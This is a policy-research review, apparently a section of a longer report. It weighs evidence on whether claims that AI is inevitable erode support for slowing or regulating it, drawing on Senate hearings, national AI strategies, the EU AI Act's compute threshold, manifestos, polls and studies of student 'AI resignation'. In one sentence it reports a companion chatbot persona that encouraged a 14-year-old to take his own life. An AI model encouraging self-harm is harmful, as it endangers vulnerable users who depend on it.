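Maas's list of 160 candidate cases of restraint can't show how often people were wrong to call restraint futile, because nobody knows how many technologies they said this about. Even if all 160 cases were real and somebody had called restraint futile in each, such claims would have been wrong 80 per cent of the time if people had made them about 200 technologies in total, but only 1.6 per cent of the time if they had made them about 10,000. Maas believes that the record undercounts restraint because unbuilt weapons get less attention than built ones. That is probably true, but the record also leaves out forgotten claims of futility that proved correct.

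A proper count would start from the claims. A historian could, for example, take every technology that witnesses before Congress called unstoppable between 1950 and 1980, and trace each one without knowing in advance how it ended. The historian would also have to decide what counts as being wrong, which the two long cases suggest is the hardest part. Strauss predicted a Soviet hydrogen bomb and Nixon predicted a supersonic airliner, and both were built. The dispute in both cases was over whether America would lose much by waiting, and for the airliner, at least, the government's own panel had already found that it probably wouldn't.

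These cases disprove the claims that people never hold back a technology they could build and that a rival's programme always makes restraint futile. Until someone makes such a count, they can't show how likely the next claim of inevitability is to be true, whether it is about AI or anything else.

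## Analyses of hearings, national strategies and public debate

Researchers have looked for inevitability claims about AI in hearing transcripts, government strategies and manifestos. They mark passages that treat the future of AI as settled, then note which policies the same person calls unrealistic. Their studies leave little doubt that people who make AI policy, or hope to influence it, often make such claims. It is harder to tell from a transcript whether the claims affect how safety warnings are received, though for one set of hearings there is also a record of what the politicians later proposed.

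### The "Oversight of AI" hearings

In 2023 and 2024, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Senator Richard Blumenthal held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". Leach analysed about 15 hours of testimony from them. She grouped statements of one to six lines into themes and looked for understandings of AI that witnesses and senators shared. She found three: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies advance the nation's values and interests by building it. She calls the third belief AI nationalism.

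Leach noticed that when senators repeated witnesses' claims about AI's benefits, they dropped the qualifications. In May 2023 Altman told the subcommittee that OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that its current systems couldn't. In July Blumenthal listed curing cancer and stopping climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach argues that such promises make almost any harm seem worth it. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the largest promise, valuing AGI at no less than $14 quadrillion, over 200 times the value of the American stock market. He had also signed that spring's open letter calling for a pause, so his belief in the benefits evidently hadn't made him careless about the harm.

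Leach's evidence on inevitability consists of a few remarks. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and anyone can send the software around the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Some experts had asked for a pause, but Blumenthal said, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared the moment to a gold rush in the Wild West, with everybody trying to get to the gold and very few law enforcers.

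She also finds the assumption in Altman's testimony, though she acknowledges that he never stated it. Altman contrasted building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" with giving people and institutions time to come to grips with the technology, but he didn't mention the option of not building it.

Dally was right about software that people had already published. But the largest models also need thousands of specialised chips, which his company sells and which can't be sent electronically. Blumenthal was predicting how people would behave, and he attributed that behaviour to a lack of rules, which he can help change as a senator.

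Leach thinks industry representatives put these ideas forward and senators took them up. The genie remarks came in the opposite order. Senator Booker made his at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally, from the industry, made his at the third, in September. Booker could have picked up the phrase from someone else in the industry, but it is common enough that he need not have.

The industry's share of the witnesses is also smaller than she suggests. She writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but she counts 21 participants in her account of the method and 16 in her findings, ten of them industry representatives. Of the 21 people listed in her appendix, eight are labelled only "tech industry", including Amodei, who runs an AI company but came to warn about AI. Three more, Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Margaret Mitchell, have that label and another one.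 All three are better known for criticising the industry, or for warning about what it builds, than for speaking on its behalf.

### A pause and a licence

Leach concludes from Blumenthal's remark about a pause that the logic of inevitability led him to think laws to slow AI, or to shape it in any meaningful way, would not pass. She adds that neither he nor Altman was willing to consider regulation that would slow the technology or limit the power of the companies developing it.

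Altman, Booker and Blumenthal nevertheless all supported regulating AI. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reports that Altman asked for an American or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Booker was one of several senators who supported a new federal agency for AI, and he did so at the same hearing where he said the genie couldn't go back. At the July hearing where he dismissed a pause, Blumenthal also said "beware of what it will do if we don't do something to control it", as his office reported in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*. In September he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework for a law that would require companies to get a licence from an independent body to develop the most sophisticated general-purpose models. To keep the licence,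 companies would have to test those models before release and report incidents.

Blumenthal believed the warnings and proposed to act on them, but not with a pause. His colleagues seem to have taken the warnings seriously too. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), written by advocates of AI safety rules, commends both the witnesses and the senators for a substantive discussion of existential risk. Belief in inevitability seems to have counted against a pause but not against other forms of caution. If it made politicians dismiss safety concerns in general, this subcommittee would have been a likely place to see that.

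Blumenthal and the supporters of a pause may have differed even less than this. On the day of the July hearing, the Future of Life Institute (2023), which had organised the pause letter, said that the federal government should be able to implement a pause. A body that can refuse licences for the most powerful models comes close to having that power. Blumenthal may have been rejecting the word "pause", or a voluntary pause by companies racing to profit from AI, more than the power to stop a dangerous project.

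The hearings can't rule out a less charitable reading, that talk of inevitability may have steered senators away from a measure the companies feared and towards licensing, which the companies could accept or expected to fail. The head of the leading company supported licensing, and critics suspected that it would suit large companies. Congress never passed the framework, but most bills fail there, including many that nobody has called futile, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of inevitability claims.

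The senators also heard the opposite view. At the last hearing, in September 2024, Blumenthal told two of the witnesses that their testimony had "assured us that the horse was not out of the barn", according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*. He feared that Congress would do too little too late, as it had with social media. Leach doesn't discuss this exchange, though it comes from one of the six hearings she studied and is directly relevant to her theme. The exchange suggests that Blumenthal, her main example of a belief in inevitability, was still open to persuasion or had never held the belief as firmly as one remark implied.

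### Unstoppable, yet easily lost

Leach points out a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Its representatives said nobody could stop AI, but they also treated it as so fragile that anything beyond light regulation might stunt it. Rijul Gupta, the head of Deep Media, warned the senators against the Chinese "state-driven approach" and contrasted it with America's historical "market-driven approach". Dally wanted any concern about abuse or national security balanced against "preserving the U.S. lead".

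The race argument removes most of the contradiction, because AI may be unstoppable even if American leadership in it is easy to lose. A person who believes both will conclude that restraint at home would not stop AI and would sacrifice that leadership. This position is coherent, and a critic can't refute it just by proving that AI isn't inevitable in general.

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2022) compares the sociotechnical imaginaries in AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary in *The Stories We Govern By*, all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They called it revolutionary, placed it in a long history of technical progress, and described it as something society needs. They then argued that an uncertain future called for leadership and policy. Bareis and Katzenbach also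 describe a lock-in, in which investing in AI and making promises about it create pressure to earn returns and fulfil the promises. This resembles van Lente's account of how promises turn into requirements.

All four governments claimed that AI was inevitable, so that claim can't explain why they wanted quite different futures and took different paths. France and Germany now apply the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI, while the United States has no comparable federal law. The claim might explain why, presumably, none of the strategies considered doing without AI. But a government that meant to do without AI would be unlikely to publish a strategy for it, so the choice of documents largely guaranteed this result.

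### From a board game to an action plan

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even before any race existed, because it could increase the risk of conflict and crowd out careful discussion of how to govern AI. They argued that an actual race would tempt developers to cut corners on safety and might give the winner far too much power. They asked researchers to describe AI in ways that encourage cooperation instead. Their paper is an argument illustrated with public statements, not a systematic study of texts.

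Events since then look much like what they feared. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, a 2026 essay by the legal scholar Boine, traces the language of racing from a board game to an act of Congress. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China, where the authorities stopped the media from covering the match live. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

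The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the Go matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into starting a space programme. By October 2018 *Wired* was writing about an AI cold war. In 2021 an American commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, complained that the defeat at Go had shocked other nations into action but not the United States. The commission acknowledged that the rivalry was unlike the space race, but its report drew heavily on Cold War comparisons. It recommended investing heavily in chip manufacturing, and Congress provided $52 billion in subsidies for this in 2022.

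Boine stresses that the Chinese plan never mentioned the United States. Many countries were publishing AI strategies at the time, including Canada four months earlier. She argues that the Cold War frame made export controls seem natural and cooperation on AI safety seem naive. American attempts to contain China then probably pushed it to develop AI faster, which made the frame more accurate, as in Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy.

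Her account is plausible, but it gives the stories too much weight. The two countries had serious disputes over trade, Taiwan and military power that were unrelated to Go. The United States also had a practical reason to subsidise chip factories, since most advanced chips came from one company in Taiwan, which China claims. Officials might have used Cold War language because the rivalry already existed. To separate the two explanations, a historian would need evidence of what officials were prepared to do before they adopted that language.

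By 2025 winning the AI race was official US policy. In January President Trump ordered that the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence". In July the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan opens by saying that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI, which it compares to the space race. It calls for less regulation, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American AI. It presents the outcome of the race as open and the danger as someone else winning, and does not justify these policies by claiming that AI will arrive whatever anyone does.

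But they did not drop AI safety altogether. The plan recommends federal research into how AI systems work inside and how to control them, and it asks government experts to test the most powerful models for risks to national security. Someone who believes in the race has reason to want both, because an army can't rely on a machine that its makers don't understand. Oldenburg and Papyshev report something similar in Britain, where the government's AI Security Institute studies the dangers of AI models because it accepts that they will inevitably become more powerful. This way of thinking did not rule out technical safety work in either country, though in the United States it left little room for a slowdown.

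### How a belief in scale became European law

Claims that AI will keep growing more powerful have also helped people who urge caution. Boine's best example is the European Union's AI Act. When officials began work on it, around 2020, they mostly had in mind programs that make decisions about people. Amazon had built a hiring tool that learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". The Dutch tax authority's fraud detection system had wrongly flagged thousands of families, and many fell into debt when they had to repay childcare benefits. So the draft focused on uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing.

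ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, didn't belong in any of these categories. Negotiators had little time and hardly any evidence about the harm that general-purpose systems might do. But people concerned with AI safety had followed OpenAI for years, and they had a theory. In January 2020 researchers at the company had reported that language models improve predictably with more data, more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and more computation. For computation the relation was roughly

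prediction error ∝ (computation)^(−0.05)

so a hundredfold increase in computation cut the error by about a fifth. Many people in AI safety came to believe that if developers kept scaling up, they would eventually reach AGI.

The advocates reasoned from this that more computation makes a model more capable and therefore riskier, so a law could use computation as a stand-in for risk. The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developers used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developers must then assess the model's risks, try to make it misbehave, protect it from theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

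A forecast that AI would keep getting more powerful thus helped to produce legal duties for the companies building it. The forecast came close to an inevitability claim, but its proponents concluded that governments should regulate the most powerful models. In Washington, Schmidt's commission used the same belief in scale to argue that whoever had the most chips would lead in AI. Within a few years, people had used one belief about the technology to argue for safety rules in Brussels and for racing in Washington. This roughly fits the idea that claims that a technology will be transformative strengthen whatever conclusion their hearers already favour.

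Boine herself thinks the threshold was a poor measure. The original relation concerns how well a model predicts text, and inferring danger from that is a guess. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI run on models well below the threshold, and they aren't on the list of high-risk uses either. Boine describes a 14-year-old who formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot persona and took his own life after it encouraged him to do so.

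This is weak support for the distraction hypothesis, because the original list was drawn up with present harms in mind and it also left out companion chatbots. Boine also has no inside account of the negotiations. A developer can calculate the amount of computation before release, and negotiators in a hurry may have liked it for that reason, whether or not they believed the forecast.

### When a warning counts as fatalism

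Researchers have also studied writers whose ideas politicians may absorb. For *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one text from each of three camps. They used the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* for people who fear extinction, Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* for accelerationists, and a statement of research philosophy from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for critics of the industry. They compared the texts' visions of the future, their values, the role they give science, and how far they present people as still able to choose, and concluded that all three camps are deterministic.

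This conclusion depends on a very broad definition of determinism, which includes conditional warnings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a conditional warning and wants governments to have an "off switch" for superhuman AI. DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities resist. The same definition would make a doctor a determinist for saying that a patient will die without an operation, although most people would take her to be recommending the operation.

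Oldenburg and Papyshev also write that DAIR does not imagine AI as inevitable and thinks people can refuse to build it, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. Their case is stronger for Andreessen, who dismisses almost every alternative to free markets and faster technology as misguided. They also find determinism in the AI Act because, they argue, sorting uses by risk assumes that lawmakers can identify the risks in advance. If "determinism" covers a ban on AI, a refusal to regulate AI and a detailed law on AI, the term can't help anyone predict how a government will respond to a warning. They acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out.

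Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, closely read a larger sample of 31 English-language texts by prominent commentators on technology, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. They classed 13 as enthusiastic about AI, 10 as catastrophist, 5 as critical of both positions and 3 as presenting several views. They then checked the texts' claims against technical research and considered their political implications.

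Garibay-Petersen and colleagues found that enthusiasts and catastrophists both describe a single future that is approaching fast. Altman expected AGI in four or five years, and Amodei expected human-level AI in two or three. Both camps demand urgent action, one to speed AI up and the other to stop it. The researchers argue that this is bad for democracy, because people who hear that only one future is possible and that there is no time to discuss it will leave decisions about AI to experts and companies.

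Some of their technical evidence is out of date. To show that the confident timelines lacked a basis, they cited GPT-4's trouble with arithmetic and allegations that a company had faked a demonstration of its coding assistant. Models have improved so much since 2024 that these examples are now weak evidence about the pace of progress. Their more general point still holds, because a forecast that turns out roughly right can have been too confident when it was made.

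The argument about urgency treats the two demands for urgent action as equivalent, but it is less convincing when applied to people who want to stop AI development. Emergencies do tend to concentrate power, and a global halt would need strong enforcement. But a pause is usually meant to gain time, and legislatures, courts and public consultations are slow. If democratic debate can't keep up with AI, slowing AI down is one of the few ways to help the debate catch up.

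The two studies also disagree about the critics. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues write that critical voices do not share the deterministic view, while Oldenburg and Papyshev write that critics do share it. Both studies draw on statements from DAIR, a small institute. They use different statements, but these were made within about a year of each other, so the disagreement probably lies in what each team counts as determinism.

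### The limits of reading

Disagreements of this kind are common in research that relies on interpretation, and there are ways to measure them. Two people can code the same passages separately and compare their results. Suppose that each marks a fifth of the passages as inevitability claims, and that they agree on 80 per cent of all passages. This sounds impressive, but by chance alone they would agree on

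0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68 per cent

A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, gives the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved:

(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

which most researchers would consider weak. These figures are invented. Neither Leach nor the two teams who studied commentators and manifestos report a real one.

A second coder would be especially useful because these researchers have strong views about what they are reading. Leach begins by quoting Emily Bender's description of "AI" as a marketing term, and she set out to find ideas that rest on familiar stories of progress or on the industry's framing of the public interest. A coder who looks for such ideas in 15 hours of testimony will find some. She gives representative examples but no counts, so a reader can't tell how often senators expressed a belief in inevitability. Oldenburg and Papyshev contrast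 determinism with the pragmatic style of government they recommend. Their readings may still be right, but a sceptical coder might have passed over some of the sentences they picked out.

In *WHO and artificial intelligence*, Tucker (2025) examined eight reports that the World Health Organization published between 2021 and 2024 on future technologies and trends. He looked for "strong" narratives, which present AI as humanlike, superintelligent, powerfully transformative or a threat to human existence, and "weak" ones about particular uses in particular settings. Strong narratives were rare and appeared only in introductions, where they helped to justify the work. Otherwise, the reports dealt with problems such as poor data, bias and missing infrastructure. Because the category of strong narratives combines promises of transformation with warnings of catastrophe, his results can't show whether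 either affects how people receive the other.

The hearings would allow a better test of the view that believing AI is inevitable rules out only some kinds of caution. A researcher could record which of the thirteen senators at the first hearing called AI unstoppable, then have someone who hadn't seen those results record which measures each senator supported over the next two years. The view would gain support if the senators who called AI unstoppable backed licensing as often as their colleagues but rarely backed a pause. Thirteen people are too few for firm conclusions, but there have been many more hearings since, in Congress and elsewhere. Without such a comparison, the examples of Blumenthal and Booker show that a politician can call AI unstoppable and still try to regulate it, but not how often this happens.

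Even a clear pattern wouldn't show whether the belief or the policy came first. Wyatt's managers say that technology requires redundancies after they have decided on them, and a senator may likewise call a pause impossible because he already opposes it, or because he expects it to lose a vote. Private records are better evidence than public testimony, where everyone is trying to persuade someone. Altman's 2015 email to Musk about the impossibility of stopping AI predates OpenAI, so he wasn't defending a company he had already built, although he was proposing one and wanted Musk's support.

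## Surveys and interviews on inevitability and support for slowing AI

When polled, most Americans seem to say that they think powerful AI is coming and that they would still like someone to hold it back.

### Expecting AI and wanting it held back

The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes closest of any poll to measuring both belief in inevitability and support for slowing AI. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, so it has a stake in the result. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which would do a wide range of tasks as well as skilled professionals, and "superhuman AI", which would clearly outperform the best people at nearly all mental work.

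The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 75 per cent of respondents expected somebody to develop expert-level AI and 67 per cent expected somebody to develop superhuman AI. About half thought developers would go ahead "quickly with minimal safeguards". But 73 per cent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 64 per cent supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until someone proves it safe.

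The published tables break these answers down by age, income and other characteristics, but they don't cross one answer with the other. The totals still settle part of the question. If 75 per cent expect expert-level AI and 64 per cent want a pause, then at least

75 + 64 − 100 = 39 per cent

must have given both answers. That is just over half of the people who expected expert-level AI. The true share could be as high as 85 per cent, if everyone who wanted a pause also expected the technology. So most people who think expert-level AI is coming have not given up on restraint. The totals can't show whether expecting it makes people less keen on a pause, because support among everyone else could be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent.

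A comparison of groups gives a further hint. The pollsters tested respondents on what AI can already do, then sorted them by score.

| Score | Expect superhuman AI to be developed | Want it never developed, or only once proven safe |
|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 72% |
| Moderate | 66% | 64% |
| Low | 54% | 49% |

The groups most certain that superhuman AI is coming were also the most in favour of holding it back. If believing in its arrival made people give up, one would expect the opposite. But high scorers were also more likely to count possible human extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI (79 per cent, against 48 per cent of low scorers), and this alone could explain their caution.

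Support for an outright pause may follow a different pattern. A pause was among the three most popular policies for low scorers, people without a degree and households earning under $50,000, all of whom were less sure than average that AI would arrive. It was not among the top three for high scorers, graduates or households earning over $100,000. This would fit if believing that AI will arrive made people less likely to support a pause but not less likely to support regulation, as seemed to be the case for Senator Blumenthal. However, the evidence is weak, because the tables rank the policies within each group without giving percentages, and poorer people may have other reasons to want a pause.

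People who rated their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert don't fit either pattern. A quarter of them expected something to prevent expert-level AI, compared with 15 per cent of all adults, yet 46 per cent supported unrestricted development. Evidently, doubting that AI is inevitable doesn't always make people want to restrain it.

### "It will happen" and "nobody can stop it"

The institute's summary describes these expectations as "perceived inevitability", but a respondent may expect superhuman AI because she thinks Congress could stop it and won't. She would then have good reason to tell a pollster that she wants a pause. To find out whether people think restraint is futile, a pollster would have to ask whether superhuman AI would arrive even if governments tried to prevent it. No large poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked this.

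Confidence in government regulation is the nearest substitute for a measure of belief in AI's inevitability. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. Sixty-seven per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) reports that in Fox News polls, the share confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly fell from 39 per cent in 2023 to 36 per cent in 2026, though a change that small may be noise.

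People still ask the government to act even though they distrust it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a national survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center in which nearly two-thirds of respondents said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. The center stresses that the two parties' supporters differ little on the subject, although they disagree about almost everything else.

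Commentators sometimes infer a belief in inevitability from polls that didn't ask about it. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes Americans as anxious about AI "even as they see its expansion as all but inevitable". It bases this on an Ipsos poll in which 63 per cent said AI products made them nervous and 63 per cent expected to use AI tools more. But people can expect to use a tool more because they find it useful, or because their employer requires it, without thinking its spread is beyond anyone's control.

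*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks to the United States, while only 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. This is surprising given how often politicians appeal to the race with China. But voters were choosing between caution and winning, and weren't given the race argument's claim that caution would be futile, which might have changed the minds of some who preferred caution.

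### The pace of AI since 2023

If years of inevitability claims were reducing public support for restraint, polls should show that support falling over time. The baseline is the 2023 AIMS (AI, Morality, and Sentience) survey of American adults, in which about 49 per cent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, a figure that Humanist Perspectives repeats. Pew and Fox News asked about the pace of AI again early in 2026, and YouGov (2026) asked twice in polls for The Economist.

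| Source | Date of poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanist Perspectives, on AIMS | 2023 | 49% | – | – |
| RealClearPolling, on Fox News | January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | – | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% |

The rise from 49 per cent compares different questions put to different samples, so it may not reflect a change in opinion. Even between two similar YouGov questions asked three weeks apart, the figure fell six points. Polls on whether AI should slow down, rather than whether it is moving too fast, seem to show a fall. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that collects such polls, lists one from August 2023 in which 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI down. In an Ipsos poll from March 2026, 66 per cent agreed that AI development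 needs to slow.

A majority probably wanted slower AI development in 2023 and still does. Inevitability claims haven't visibly eroded that support to the point of collapse, but warnings about AI also became more common over the same years and may have offset their effect. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in February 2026, so many people presumably use AI while wishing it would slow down.

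Almost all of these polls predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey from August, in which 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation. *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* found similar attitudes outside the United States, with 62 per cent of Germans and 64 per cent of Spaniards in two large surveys supporting "much stricter" oversight of commercial AI research.

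### What agreement is worth

Survey respondents can agree that AI should slow down without paying a tax or giving up a medicine, and they can want things that conflict. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 83 per cent called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, so many people who wanted a pause also wanted something that a pause might delay.

Small changes in wording can also change the answers considerably. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 71 per cent of respondents agreed with a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI down, and 37 per cent agreed with a statement opposing it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) prints the two statements, which are identical except that one begins "I support" and the other "I oppose". The figures add up to 108 per cent, so if the same people rated both statements, at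 least 8 per cent agreed with both. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, and researchers can partly cancel this tendency by averaging the two answers, as they did here.

Respondents also seem to distinguish poorly between mild and drastic policies. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 63 per cent supported a ban on developing AI that is generally smarter than humans, nearly as many as supported a slowdown, which is a far milder measure. They may have been expressing unease about AI in general rather than choosing a policy. The research group Rethink Priorities raised this concern about its own 2023 poll on a pause, warning that questions on such an unfamiliar subject might produce "pseudo-opinions", or answers people make up on the spot.

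Support for slowing AI is also weak evidence that people accept warnings of catastrophe. In one poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21 per cent named lost jobs. YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed with several statements about AI, without saying who had made them. Only 22 per cent agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that if anybody builds artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, while 50 per cent disagreed. In the same poll, 65 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 43 per cent of respondents held that view without agreeing with Yudkowsky's claim. They may still think there is some risk, since a person who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent should disagree with a statement that it is certain.

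Claims that AI will be transformative drew much more agreement. Sixty-five per cent agreed with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, that AI will open up ways of doing things that we can't imagine today. The same share thought AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 30 per cent must have held both views. People can therefore believe that AI will transform life and still want it to arrive more slowly.

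### AI resignation

Polls show what people want, but they show less well whether people think their wishes matter. *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) uses the term "AI resignation" for the feeling that AI has already determined the future and that one has no power to shape it. The researchers developed the idea after working with German school students aged 15 to 18.

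Their 2026 article is mainly conceptual and takes its examples from a companion study, Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2025), in *KI-Resignation als Zukunftsgefühl*. In 2024 and 2025 the researchers ran more than 20 workshops for classes in grades 10 to 12 in Lower Saxony, North Rhine-Westphalia and Berlin. The workshops covered social media, AI tools, data protection and the use of data to predict behaviour. The study is auto-ethnographic: the researchers used their own experience of running the workshops as evidence.

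One student in grade 11 had always wanted to become an architect but was no longer sure, because "AI will probably be able to do that soon anyways". Another said, "I think we're all just getting dumber". Many students tried to limit their screen time with app locks, then switched them off. They usually blamed themselves for this, and rarely the companies that design apps to hold their attention.

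Siebold and colleagues describe four ways the students felt conflicted. They enjoyed digital services but felt dependent on them. ChatGPT made schoolwork easy but made them doubt they were learning anything. They felt responsible for controlling their own use but kept failing. They also had ambitions for a future they suspected was already closed.

In this account, inevitability claims and resignation reinforce each other. Companies and the media present AI as unstoppable, which encourages resignation. Resigned people then keep using systems they distrust and stop imagining alternatives, and so "help transform rhetorical inevitability into a social fact". This resembles Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, except that the people who fulfil it don't want it to come true.

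The companion study attributes resignation both to public talk about AI and its risks and to everyday experience with phones and apps. If everyday experience matters most, students would feel much the same even if executives stopped calling AI inevitable. If talk of AI's risks also contributes, people who warn about AI may be adding to the feeling of helplessness.

The students' remarks are weak evidence that inevitability claims cause resignation. Mühlhoff, Siebold and Witschas (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz im gesellschaftlichen Diskurs*, explain that the project was meant to get students to notice and discuss their powerlessness, resignation or uncertainty. The workshop leaders who encouraged this also recorded the results. About 20 classes in three German states can't represent a generation, and there was no comparison group that had heard fewer inevitability claims, so nobody can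 tell how much those claims contributed. The students' worries were also about careers, learning and screen time, so they don't show how the students would respond to a proposal to slow AI down.

In American polls, young adults are more pessimistic about AI than older people on some questions and more optimistic on others. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over. But YouGov found adults under 45 more hopeful than older people about AI's effect on their own lives, and more satisfied with its pace. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, also found that results varied between surveys and that many people had mixed feelings.

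### The precedent of privacy

Nora Draper and Joseph Turow described a similar condition in 2019, which they called digital resignation. Siebold and colleagues summarize it as wanting to control one's personal data while believing that this is impossible. Draper and Turow saw it as a rational response to companies that make control very difficult, not as ignorance or laziness. AI resignation is meant to be broader. It also covers how people learn, what careers they hope for, and whether they can influence society's future.

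Unlike the AI polls, privacy researchers have usefully asked the same people both what they want and what they expect. In a 2015 survey of about 1,500 American internet users, Turow and two colleagues asked whether people wanted control over what marketers could learn about them, and whether they had come to accept that they had little. Fifty-eight per cent agreed with both statements, so they still wanted control they had stopped expecting.

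Something similar may be true of AI. *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives* reports that in an earlier Pew survey, 57 per cent of Americans believed they had little or no control over how AI is used in their lives, and 61 per cent wanted more control. People who can't keep AI out of their own lives may want the government to do it for them, so personal powerlessness could increase support for regulation. Collective powerlessness is more damaging, since Mühlhoff and colleagues report that failed attempts at regulation made the students feel considerably more helpless. They also argue that students can regain confidence by discussing the problem together and treating it as political.

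The history of privacy also shows that a widespread public wish can have little effect on legislation. Congress passed no general privacy law in the ten years after Turow's survey. Resignation may be harmful because it keeps people from campaigning or voting on an issue, even while they tell pollsters they want something done.

### What specialists want, and what they say in public

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) compared the views of 400 registered American voters with those of 120 specialists who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Asked "what should we do about risks from advanced AI?", with options that ranged from pausing AI to accelerating it, voters chose slower options than the specialists did. Voters also rated the survey's 18 risks as more likely and more harmful, which could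 explain why they preferred slower options even if both groups thought AI equally inevitable.

The specialists who took part may not be typical of their field. The researchers emailed about 8,000 specialists and offered a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work, but only 1.5 per cent agreed to take part.

Interviews can reveal doubts that a questionnaire would miss. The British specialists Galanos interviewed worried about hype and often exaggerated to win funding. Galanos divides them into two broad types. Some were "romantic" visionaries who wanted to advance AI as a science. Others treated hype as an opportunity and adapted their interests and proposals to whatever government strategies funded. A researcher of the second type might repeat in a grant application that AI is certain to transform medicine without having much of an opinion on whether it will.

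The specialists also agreed that they had no shared definition of AI, and some doubted that anyone could define it. This complicates any survey that asks whether "AI" can be stopped, since one respondent may be thinking of a program that reads X-rays and another of a machine that replaces scientists. The specialists spoke before ChatGPT was released and may be less doubtful today. Their views on funding are more useful here than their views on slowing AI down, which was hardly a public issue at the time.

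### Which belief comes first

If a pollster did ask whether governments could stop AI, and people who said no were less supportive of a pause, the answers wouldn't show why. The belief might have weakened their support, or, as with the senators, they might have used it to justify a view they already held. A failed law might also have changed both the belief and the support, by making regulation look hopeless and supporting it seem pointless.

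Even the direction of any effect is hard to guess. People sometimes accept an outcome because it seems certain (rationalization), and sometimes resist it harder because they feel someone is taking away their freedom (reactance). Interviewing the same people several times would show whether their belief in inevitability or their support for slowing AI changed first, but an event such as losing a job could still change both. Researchers can rule that out only by choosing at random who hears that AI is inevitable.

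## Experiments on how framing changes beliefs about AI risk

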